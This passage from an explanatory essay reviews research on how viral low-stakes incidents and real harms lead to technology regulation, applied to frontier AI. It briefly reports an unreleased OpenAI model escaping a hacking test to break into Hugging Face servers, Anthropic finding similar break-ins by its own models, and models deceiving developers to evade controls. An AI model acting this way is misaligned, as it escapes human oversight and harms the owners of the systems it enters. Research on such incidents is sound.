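# Low-stakes viral incidents and real harms as causes of technology regulation

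## How an event gets a problem onto a government's agenda

Governments often regulate a technology after something has gone wrong with it. In some cases people died, while in others nobody was harmed but millions watched a clip of the event or repeated a joke about it. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how events lead officials to consider legislating on conditions they had ignored. Their work bears on whether an incident must harm people to lead to regulation, or whether widespread public attention is enough.

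The question matters for frontier AI because many of the harms people fear from it have not happened. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them. This group changes within months. Most of the evidence on how events affect rules comes from older subjects, such as oil spills, earthquakes and crime.

### Why officials attend to few problems at once

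In this literature, an agenda is the list of problems that officials are giving serious attention at a given time. The list is short because attention is scarce. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain this scarcity with the social scientist Herbert Simon's idea that people can consciously deal with only one or a few things at a time, and that political systems face a similar limit.

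Governments cope with the volume of issues by dividing the work. Small communities of specialists (agency staff, members of a legislative subcommittee, the industries concerned) handle thousands of issues at once, mostly out of public sight, and change the rules in small steps. Congress and the president take up the prominent issues a few at a time, and large changes tend to happen at that level. An incident can move a problem from the specialists to the top of government.

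Reaching the agenda comes before adoption, when a government makes a binding rule. Baumgartner and colleagues treat a place on the agenda as a precondition for major change, but add that reform often fails later, when officials have to decide.

### Problems, proposals and politics

The best-known account of how a problem reaches a government's agenda is the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon based the book on 247 interviews he conducted between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to it. He described three "streams" that run through government more or less independently of one another.

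The problem stream consists of conditions that compete for officials' attention as problems to solve. Officials learn about these conditions from statistics, feedback on existing programmes and events. The policy stream consists of proposals, which analysts, civil servants and advocates may have been refining for years. The politics stream includes elections, the balance of parties, pressure from interest groups and the national mood as politicians perceive it.

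A recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics occasionally coincide for a short period, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window closes when the crisis passes, key people leave, the problem seems fixed or no single proposal emerges, according to the Commons Library summary of his book. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that uses the window to promote a proposal it already has. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, counts lobbyists and campaigners among the visible entrepreneurs and academics among the hidden ones. Existing proposals have a large advantage because, by the time a government turns its attention to a problem, it is usually too late to design a solution from nothing.

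Kingdon gave events a modest part in setting the agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes him as saying that problems need "a little push", which may come from a crisis or disaster, a policymaker's personal experience or "a powerful symbol that catches on". Because a symbol does not need victims, even in the original theory a harmless incident could provide that push if enough people remembered it.

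Later scholars found that a single window was not enough. The 2015 model by Herweg and colleagues, as described by Signé, separates an agenda window from a decision window. In the agenda window, entrepreneurs join a problem to a solution and produce a worked-out proposal. In the decision window, they need votes to pass it, so vetoes and party numbers matter. An incident that greatly helps a proposal in the agenda window may not help it pass.

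### Which events qualify

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. Thomas Birkland, a scholar of disaster policy, gave it a definition that researchers could apply to cases, first in the 1997 book *After Disaster* and then in a 1998 article, "Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting". An event has to meet five criteria:

1. It is sudden, so that neither officials nor interest groups can prepare their positions.
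2. It is relatively rare. Fatal road crashes happen every day, and for that reason a single one seldom stands out.
3. People can reasonably define it as harmful "or revealing the possibility of future harms".
4. The harm, actual or potential, falls or could fall mainly on a definable area or "community of interest", such as the towns along one coast or the passengers of one type of aircraft.
5. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, which leaves officials little chance to deal with it quietly.

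The third criterion matters most for incidents without victims. An event can meet it by revealing possible future harm, even if it has caused none. The fourth criterion covers harms that an event merely "suggests", which confirms that this was deliberate. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Whether an AI incident meets it therefore depends on what the incident revealed and how people learned of it. This applies to the 2026 incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

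DeLeo and colleagues applied the same criteria to COVID-19, which had by then killed more than two million people. They concluded that the pandemic was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because it was not sudden, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to one area. It still greatly affected what Congress and the news media discussed. A focusing event is therefore one of several ways a problem can reach the agenda, as is the slow accumulation of statistics.

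Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention a given event will draw. The damage from a sunken ship is plain to see, but when an event has hurt no one, people can disagree about whether it points to a possible future harm, and a company with something to lose can always answer that it was a fluke. An event meets the third criterion if a reasonable person could see a warning in it, even if officials do not.

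### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares four hazards in the United States and finds that the politics differed from one to the next. The clearest case of an event leading to legislation was the grounding of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in 1989. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for fourteen years. Public outrage at the highly visible damage ended the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less tangible effects and less concrete political results.

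The comparison is not enough to show that visible damage leads to legislation and invisible danger does not. Birkland stresses that nuclear power was already a polarised subject in 1979, so the two cases differ in their politics as well as their damage. The oil bill also followed fourteen years of debate. If nobody had drafted any legislation beforehand, an equally bad spill might have led to little more than hearings.

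Earthquakes and hurricanes are a fairer comparison, since both kill people and destroy buildings. Birkland found that they differed in who responded. Seismologists and engineers were an organised community that had long pressed for federal work on earthquake safety, and after an earthquake they turned discussion in Congress towards reducing the damage from the next one. Hurricane safety had no comparably strong advocates, and discussion after a hurricane focused more on relief for the places it had struck.

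Such a community of experts matters because its members can explain within days what an event means, have a proposal ready, and keep working on the subject after reporters stop covering it. Signé draws a similar lesson from Birkland's 1998 article, which is that an event's effect on the agenda may depend on existing public interest, on how clear its causes and harms are, and on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Experts may matter even more after an incident that did no damage, because somebody has to persuade officials that it revealed a danger.

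Organised advocates do not always win a new rule, because their opponents organise too. School shootings in the United States have victims, a national audience and committed advocates, yet they do not often lead to policy change. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to the intensity of the conflict. Rival policy entrepreneurs flood the debate with their own account of the problem to crowd out the other side's. They also cite O'Donovan (2017), which found that one-off events tend not to open policy windows and that these open as experience with a problem accumulates. Studying only the incident immediately before a law will therefore probably overstate that incident's influence.

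### How attention fades and what it leaves behind

Public attention to a problem rarely lasts. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, only some experts or interest groups worry about a bad condition. In the second, often after dramatic events, the public becomes alarmed about the problem and confident that society can solve it quickly. In the third, people realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as people feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and attention moves to a newer issue. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

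Not every problem follows this path. Downs thought it was likely for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and don't stay exciting for long. His example of a shared benefit was the car, which millions of people keep buying even though it causes smog and congestion.

Downs added that governments may create agencies and programmes during the alarmed stage of the cycle, and that these almost always survive the loss of interest. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, including defence and welfare, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it.

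That supports Downs, with reservations. Housing activity peaked in the 1940s and was at about the same level before and after the peak. The federal government also took on many new tasks over those fifty years, so one would expect later decades to look busier in many fields even without a cycle. More usefully, Peters and Hogwood point out that Downs left it unclear whether government acts before or after the public notices the cost. If it acts before, an agency with staff, a budget and clients exists by the time interest fades, and it will not dissolve by itself. A brief burst of attention can therefore leave a lasting rule, provided a proposal is ready to pass before the burst ends.

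Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied the same pattern over longer periods and called it punctuated equilibrium, in which policy in most fields barely moves for years and then changes abruptly. In the quiet years, a closed group of institutions and interests often controls the field, supported by a widely accepted favourable image. They call this a "policy monopoly". American nuclear power was once associated with economic progress and technical expertise, and its monopoly began to collapse when opponents spread images of danger and environmental damage. When a monopoly breaks down, new participants demand a say, each move makes another more likely, and the institutions they set up can remain after the public has lost interest.

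Federal budgets show the pattern. Baumgartner and colleagues plotted the yearly percentage changes in sixty categories of US spending from 1947 to 2003. Compared with a bell curve, the plot has many more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more extreme ones.

A small event can trigger a sudden change in policy. In this theory, policy is like a pile of sand on which grains fall one at a time. Most grains do nothing, some start a small slide, and a few bring down much of the pile. A "mighty blow" can set off a change in policy, and so can minor events that add up. A trivial incident can therefore precede a major law, but the incident explains little without the pressure that had built up before it. The theory does not claim to predict which incident will set off a change, or when.

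Once attention to a problem starts to grow, it is hard to tell what is causing what. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues decline to name coverage, concern or hearings as the primary cause. Similarly, a viral incident that precedes a hearing by a week may not be the main cause of that hearing.

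### From news coverage to lasting rules

Claims that an incident "led to regulation" often fail to distinguish between outcomes that differ greatly in how hard they are to achieve. The table puts five of these outcomes in order. The figures come from the 2006 essays, which include an early version of *Representation and American Governing Institutions* (Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson, 2009). For each topic, the researchers correlated the share of Americans who named it in Gallup polls as the country's most important problem with the amount of activity on it over about fifty years. A value of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

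| Outcome | Measure | Average correlation, 16 topics | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| News attention | *New York Times* stories | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Hearings | Congressional hearings | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Bills introduced | Bills in Congress | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Binding rules adopted | Federal statutes | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| Rules still enforced years later | No measure in the study | – | – |

Public concern matches what Congress discusses more closely than what it enacts. The researchers attribute the weaker match for statutes to "institutional friction", the effort needed to get both chambers and the president to agree. Hearings that consider no bill also track public concern better (0.32) than hearings on legislation (0.20). Few bills become law, which is consistent with this pattern. The study's records contain about 379,000 bills and 17,044 statutes over nearly the same period, or about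 one law for every 22 bills.

The near-zero correlations for science and technology are somewhat suspect because Americans seldom name the subject as the country's most important problem, which leaves little change in opinion for Congress to respond to. The correlations also compare whole topics across years, so they don't measure the effect of any single event.

Schiff (2024), in research that Signé reviews, found that policymakers' attention to AI followed public attention to it on social media. The effect held when people discussed the economics of AI but disappeared when they discussed its ethics, even though policymakers' own interest in ethics was growing. The public may be able to put AI on the agenda but not choose which part of the subject officials take up.

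Even a new law is weak evidence that an incident changed anything. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after a disaster mainly give more money to existing programmes without examining whether those programmes work. Others lose their funding or their enforcers once attention fades. Enforcement years later determines whether anyone is safer, but it is the hardest of the five outcomes to measure.

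## What counts as a low-stakes incident, a viral one and a real harm

People who claim that an incident led to regulation often confuse how much damage it did with how far news of it spread. A low-stakes incident does little or no damage to people, property or rights, whatever it may suggest about the future. An incident is viral if news of it spreads quickly because many people pass it on, regardless of the damage. A real harm is a death, injury, financial loss or violation of rights that has already happened to identifiable people.

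### Damage and attention vary separately

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including taxpayers' financial data and the files of domestic violence victims. The press barely covered the attack, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026).

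In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped from a test of its hacking ability and broken into the servers of Hugging Face. By 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had called in OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. The Mexican breach did far more damage, based on what is publicly known.

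*What Makes a Warning Shot?* attributes the difference largely to presentation. OpenAI itself announced that the Hugging Face intrusion mattered, while the details of the Mexican case came from lesser-known security firms. The essay also concedes that OpenAI's model had exploited a previously unknown software flaw, which was new and worrying in itself. A more mundane explanation is that the victims in the Mexican case were in Mexico, while the officials were in the United States.

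Damage and attention also diverged in two cyberattacks from before capable AI agents. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay from August 2026, compares the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity companies with the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. The Ukrainian attack cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security community. The Colonial Pipeline attack did no physical damage and didn't reach the pipeline's control systems, but the company suspended operations, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. The cases in both essays were chosen to make a point, so they show that attention can be out of proportion to damage, but not how often this happens.

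Some accidents are neither very damaging nor widely known. In June 2025 an unmanned US Navy vessel flipped a support boat during an experiment, and the AI Incident Database lists only one press report about it.

### Damage, signal and emotion

What people do about an incident also depends on its signal value and the main emotion it arouses. Signal value is how much the incident changes people's estimate of future harm, separate from the damage the incident itself caused. The ratings below are rough, and the last column depends on the audience.

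| Incident | Damage done | Future harm suggested | Main emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI search summaries recommend glue on pizza (2024) | None known | Little | Amusement |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", threatens users (2023) | None known | Disputed | Amusement and alarm |
| OpenAI's model breaks into Hugging Face (2026) | Limited | Much | Alarm |
| A school's gun detector reacts to a bag of crisps (2025) | Some, to a few students | Some | Amusement or outrage |
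| An attacker uses chatbots to rob Mexican agencies (2025–26) | Great | Much | Alarm, among specialists |
| The chatbot Grok makes fake images of people without consent (2026) | Great in total | Much | Outrage |

A headline can make a harmful incident look trivial. An AI system at a high school in Baltimore County raised a gun alert over a student holding a bag of Doritos. Staff recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but police came anyway, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. Four students have sued, alleging that some officers had guns drawn and that police handcuffed and searched them. Most readers took the incident as a joke about a snack. If the students' account is right, it also did them real harm and could have ended much worse.

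### Near misses, demonstrations, hoaxes and surprises

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm and by chance or a last safeguard did not. In the spring of 2026 the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, repeats a CNN source's judgement that the mistake "almost started a war". It did no damage, but neither did the pizza recipe, and nobody would call the recipe a near miss. The difference is how close a serious harm came. (Whether people take a near miss as a warning or as reassurance is a separate question, which psychologists have studied by experiment.)

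Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, discusses the ship alongside the 1983 false alarm in which the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to report an apparent American missile launch. The public learned about the ship only in September, months after the incident, so the incident doesn't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well.

Researchers who stage a laboratory demonstration arrange the conditions under which a model misbehaves, so sceptics can reply that it misbehaved because someone set it up to. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also distinguishes between staged and unstaged misbehaviour. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls can count as a "critical safety incident" under the law, but not if it does so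 in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Although the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test, it was hard to dismiss, in large part because it ended on another company's servers.

A hoax is a reported event that did not happen, or did not happen as described. It can alarm millions of people, but it should lose its signal value once they learn the truth. Wrongly blaming a technology for a real harm has a similar effect. After an American missile strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people, critics blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign said humans were at fault. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that an incident can change AI policy only if people believe AI caused it, whether or not it did. That is plausible in the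 short run, but opponents will find a rule easier to attack if the incident used to justify it is discredited.

In a capability surprise, a rival or a company reveals that it can do more than people thought, but nothing goes wrong. One example is the Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* calls Sputnik the warning shot that set off the space race. The United States responded by building faster. An impressive AI product launch may likewise frighten officials into spending more on the technology rather than restricting it.

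### Whether a warning shot needs victims

People who write about AI risk disagree over whether a warning shot must do damage. A reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The entry uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern about such a risk, including the publication of a persuasive book.

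AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) takes the term "fire alarm" from a 2017 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his usage, a fire alarm creates common knowledge that it is time to act and that acting is socially acceptable, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that everyone else does too. A fire alarm might therefore contain no new information, but officials who already worried in private would learn that they could say so.

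The writer Gwern takes almost the opposite view from the EA Forum. Gwern argues that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, because if something terrible had happened it would be a disaster, and that people can always deny it was a warning. Gwern therefore calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern's example is Sydney, which one observer might treat as a warning shot and another as an "easily patched minor bug".

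Other definitions classify an event by its effect. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* counts a warning shot as convincing if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. This definition is clear, but it is useless for finding out which events persuade policymakers, because an event that failed to persuade them would not qualify.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* avoids most of this problem by treating the event and its success separately. It lists eight conditions for success:

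- The event is likely to happen at all.
- It comes early enough for a response to help.
- It makes a visceral impression.
- It is sudden.
- It is unexpected.
- People attribute it to AI.
- It turns them against further AI development.
- A policy response is ready, with advocates in a position to promote it.

Several of these repeat Birkland and Kingdon. The essay concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an appropriate response. Its authors want an immediate halt to advancing frontier AI, so a law requiring companies to report incidents would presumably not satisfy them. The same evidence allows more optimism if the question is only whether incidents lead to rules.

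If a warning shot must be a catastrophe, people who are waiting for one are waiting for a great many deaths. *Warning shots*, another August 2026 essay, reports that many people have said they hope for one, and calls this grim. It counts the Hugging Face incident as a "less harmful" warning shot that can still help.

For the study of regulation, the most useful definition is an event short of catastrophe that leads people to take a larger future danger seriously. The event may cause damage but doesn't have to. A new incident is therefore only a candidate, like Birkland's potential focusing events, until it has had that effect.

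### Hard cases

Humiliation by a fake image is a real harm, though it can look minor next to a death, because the person in the picture is identifiable and someone has violated their rights or dignity. Such harms are hard to add up. At the peak of the Grok episode, the chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while millions together would reach 4 or 5.

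Researchers devised eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and tried them on ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. The Grok images qualified only because one criterion groups incidents that share a cause. The EU's AI Act and SB 53 have no working equivalent of that criterion, so a regulator who follows them could examine each image separately without ever counting them together.

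Some diffuse harms have no beginning either. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. The figure does not establish that the chatbot caused their distress. Even if the chatbot did cause it, the public would have no sudden event to learn about, and the problem would have to reach the agenda through statistics or individual cases.

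Harm may also become known only later. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) connects chatbot flattery, which can seem like a comic flaw, with high-profile cases of psychosis and suicide. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only when it went back through its data after OpenAI's disclosure. An incident should therefore count as low-stakes or harmful according to what officials knew when they acted, since what they learned afterwards cannot have influenced them.

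Finally, an event that is trivial to the public can feel personal to legislators. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. The staged demonstration injured no one, but it showed lawmakers that they could be victims of such errors, and its signal value was probably higher for those 28 than for anyone else.

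### Why incident counts are a poor measure of danger

Researchers who compare incidents with rules usually turn to two public collections. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and keeps a leaderboard to encourage them. By October 2025 it contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that scans the news for incidents.

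The two collections count different things. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred. The OECD's monitor gives other entries different labels. For example, it labels *Deployment of AI-Powered Autonomous Vessels to Track Chinese Ghost Fleets* (2026) "complementary information" because the story described neither harm nor an imminent risk. Counting every entry as an incident would therefore include this story, in which the boats worked as intended. Legal definitions are narrower still. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which include deaths and serious damage to health or property but not near misses.

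Even with one definition, incident counts are hard to interpret. They depend on how likely each use of the technology is to cause harm, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. If use doubles and nothing else changes, the count should roughly double even though the technology is no more dangerous.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat AI incident data the way epidemiologists treat patchy data on a disease. They adjust for reporting delays, the amount of use and media attention, then place each type of incident in one of six phases: no recorded cases, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic without effective controls, endemic with controls, and rare with controls.

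The researchers used data on self-driving cars to check the results. California requires companies testing these cars to report collisions within ten days, regardless of press coverage. The researchers compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly figures were only weakly correlated (0.123). Allowing for late reporting raised the correlation to only 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

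They also assigned phases to the months using each source separately. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.062, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The database had no incidents for more than half the months.

Part of the mismatch arises because California's record includes minor bumps that no newspaper would report, while the database's list of self-driving incidents also covers Tesla crashes and a few events in other states. The comparison still shows that a count built from news stories is a bad guide to how often these cars collide. Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who read the reports can do better than an automatic classification. They identify several real turning points that way, but only in hindsight, which is a fairly easy test.

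There is no official record of deepfakes to check against, so the researchers estimated use from the popularity of eight software tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and publicity from Google searches. After adjusting for both, they found a lasting rise across 296 incidents from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The finding held when they changed the model's settings, but software popularity is a weak proxy for how many fakes people make.

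The databases can also create publicity. In 2026 the AI Incident Database said in a blog post that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues recommend tools that flag overrepresented incidents, including "viral but low-severity cases". Until such tools exist, deaths, injuries and financial losses measure damage more reliably than the number of incidents does, and the number of press reports per incident is better used as a measure of attention.

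## How closely attention and lawmaking follow the amount of damage

Events that kill more people usually get more news coverage and more government action, so it is hard to tell whether officials are responding to the damage or to the coverage. Several researchers have tried to separate the two, most convincingly in cases where coverage changed for reasons unrelated to the damage.

### How competing news affects disaster relief

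The clearest evidence comes from US aid to other countries after natural disasters. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) opens with two storms in India. The first killed 250 people and affected 40,000 when there was little other news, and American television networks covered it. Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief money. About a year later, in May 1999, another storm killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the Columbine school massacre, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, whose victims received no US government relief.

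Two storms are weak evidence, so the researchers assembled data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief after 19 percent of them, and the evening news covered about 10 percent. A simple comparison of covered and uncovered disasters would be misleading, because worse disasters attract both reporters and aid, and officials who already want to help may alert the press. Earlier research had this weakness. Three political scientists found that each *New York Times* story about a disaster was associated with over half a million dollars of extra US relief, according to Marginal Revolution's *What determines foreign aid after a disaster?* (2005). They adjusted for the size of the disaster, but no such adjustment captures everything that makes a disaster serious.

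Eisensee and Strömberg avoided this problem by comparing disasters during the Olympic Games with similar disasters at other times. The Games take up airtime, and their dates are unrelated to how badly an earthquake damages a country. If disasters during the Games get less relief, the most likely reason is that sport pushed them off the news. As a second measure of competing news, they used the number of minutes the networks spent on their top three stories, averaged over the forty days after each disaster. On the night O. J. Simpson was acquitted of murder in 1995, for example, the top three stories took up sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

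A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. It had to kill three times as many people as a disaster on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

A disaster in the busiest news period had to kill about 5.6 times as many people as one in the quietest to have the same chance of relief. Each extra minute spent on the top stories lowered that chance by 0.78 percentage points, and the busiest period had 9.77 more minutes than the quietest, so the chance was 7.6 points lower. Each increase of one in the natural logarithm of deaths raised the chance by 4.42 points. Making up the 7.6 points therefore took an increase of 7.6 / 4.42, or 1.72, in the logarithm, which means multiplying deaths by e^1.72, or about 5.6.

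For most disasters, one news story made little difference. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, for example, was certain to receive relief with or without television. The researchers think coverage raised the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points on average. But for disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, they estimate an effect of around 70 points, with a wide margin of error. Such disasters were probably also borderline cases for aid. Coverage therefore mattered most when the damage was serious enough for officials to consider relief but not serious enough to guarantee it.

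The type and location of a disaster also affected whether the networks covered it. They covered around 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, but less than 5 percent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. The researchers estimated that a food shortage would have to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage, and that a disaster in Africa would have to kill 45 times as many as a similar one in Europe.

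The volcano figure is an extrapolation. A tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of coverage by only about ten percentage points, so offsetting a large gap in coverage between two types of disaster would take an enormous number of deaths. Officials also sometimes gave relief after disasters that television ignored. They gave it after 30 percent of droughts and 27 percent of volcanic eruptions, although the droughts did far more harm on average.

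Two checks supported the main result. Neither measure of competing news was related to the recorded severity of the disasters, and the effect of the Olympics was just as strong without the politically contentious Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984. It is still unclear why coverage mattered. Voters may have lobbied for relief, or officials may have wanted good publicity or taken the coverage as a sign that the public cared.

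Declaring a disaster was also unusually easy. An ambassador could do it alone and, for most of the period, release up to $25,000. A declaration needed no vote and imposed no obligations on anyone, so it is weak evidence about binding rules, which usually have organised opponents.

### From news stories to legislators' attention

News coverage can start a public discussion even when nothing new has happened. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) showed this in an experiment with 33 mostly small American news outlets. In each of 35 trials, two to five outlets prepared articles on a subject within a broad policy area such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose one for publishing the articles. They ruled out stories based on breaking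 news, so no new damage could explain the response.

On the first day, the articles increased the number of Twitter posts about the policy area by 19.4 percent. Over the week they led to about 13,166 extra posts (62.7 percent of a normal day's volume, or 10.4 percent of a normal week's). The effect had disappeared by the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took, though this may be only because different people were posting.

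Larger outlets may have much larger effects. When the *New York Times* reported on fracking and drinking water at a quiet time, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 percent for a day, though this was a single observation outside the experiment. The effect measured in the experiment was about a hundredth the size of the Twitter response to a new episode of the television drama *Scandal*. A viral joke can easily produce more posts than serious policy reporting, so the number of posts is a poor guide to whether officials will take an interest.

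In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) studied whether legislators follow such discussions or lead them. They compared 651,116 tweets by members of Congress in 2013 and 2014 with about 45 million by samples of the public. They used software to sort the tweets by topic, kept 46 political issues, and examined whose attention tended to change first, allowing for the influence of the news media.

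Legislators followed more than they led. If Republican supporters raised the share of their tweets on an issue by 10 percentage points for one day, members of Congress from both parties would give that issue about 3 additional points of attention in total over the next fifteen days. The same increase by members of Congress would raise Republican supporters' attention by only 0.75 to 1.25 points.

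Both parties paid most attention to their own supporters. A 10-point rise in attention to an issue among a random sample of Twitter users predicted a rise of 2 points among Democrats in Congress and 1.5 among Republicans. Such rises are rare because most people tweet little about politics. An incident that briefly amuses the whole country may therefore interest legislators less than one that holds the attention of their party's most committed voters.

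These results describe timing and do not establish causes. The data would look much the same if a leaked document caught everyone's attention and party supporters simply tweeted about it first. Tweeting about an issue also takes a legislator almost no effort.

### Mass shootings and the number of gun bills

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty US states between 1990 and 2014. They defined a mass shooting as an attack that killed at least four people, at least three of whom were not relatives or partners of the killer, and that was unrelated to gangs, drugs or other crime. They compared changes in legislation in states that had a mass shooting with those in other states over the same years. Nobody can predict when or where these attacks will happen, so the difference is a reasonable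 estimate of their effect.

In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the state where it happened introduced about 15 percent more gun bills, or 2.4 more in an average state. Each additional death was associated with a further 2.3 percent increase, so the response depended on the amount of damage. But mass shootings caused only about 0.13 percent of gun deaths, and legislators responded much less to other gun deaths.

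The researchers estimate that it would take about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to have as much effect on the number of bills as one death in a mass shooting. An imaginary state with five million residents, whose legislators introduce 16 gun bills in a normal year, shows how the comparison works:

1. A gunman kills five people, which is 0.1 deaths per 100,000 residents.
2. In the researchers' model, each mass-shooting death per 100,000 residents has a coefficient of 1.427. The attack therefore multiplies the number of bills by e^(0.1 × 1.427), or 1.153, which means about 2.5 more bills.
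3. The coefficient for ordinary gun homicides is 0.011. Five more of those multiply the number of bills by e^(0.1 × 0.011), or 1.0011, which means about 0.02 more bills.
4. The ratio of the coefficients is 1.427 / 0.011, or about 130. (The published figure of 125 presumably comes from less rounded numbers.) It would therefore take about 650 extra ordinary homicides to produce the same 2.5 bills. At the average rate in the data, this state has about 188 gun homicides a year.

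The ratio is very uncertain because the standard error for ordinary homicides is 0.048, more than four times the estimate. The true effect could be zero, or large enough to bring the ratio down to about 14. Ordinary homicides also do not happen at random, and their victims differ from those of mass shootings in ways that may influence legislators.

Public mass shootings can have a larger effect per death than ordinary gun homicides but a smaller total effect, because they kill far fewer people. In slides on the same research, Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra count 940 deaths in public mass shootings from 1989 to 2014, against 341,112 ordinary gun homicides. Even if each mass-shooting death counted 125 times as much as an ordinary gun homicide, their combined weight would be only about a third that of the ordinary homicides.

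News coverage may explain much of the response to mass shootings. An hour of gun-related coverage on the evening news in the ten days after an attack was associated with 13 percent more bills. When the model included coverage, the estimated effect of the shooting itself fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. However, deadlier attacks get more coverage, and with only 169 mass shootings in the data, the effects of coverage and death toll are hard to separate.

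### Why more bills did not mean stricter laws

Relief, public discussion and bills all increased with attention. There is much less evidence on binding rules, and it does not show the same pattern. Luca and colleagues hired eight people to read summaries of the enacted laws and judge whether each one tightened or loosened gun control. The table compares the year after a mass shooting with other years, according to which party controlled the legislature.

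| Outcome | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +48% | +11%, not significant |
| Gun laws enacted | +32% | +7%, not significant |
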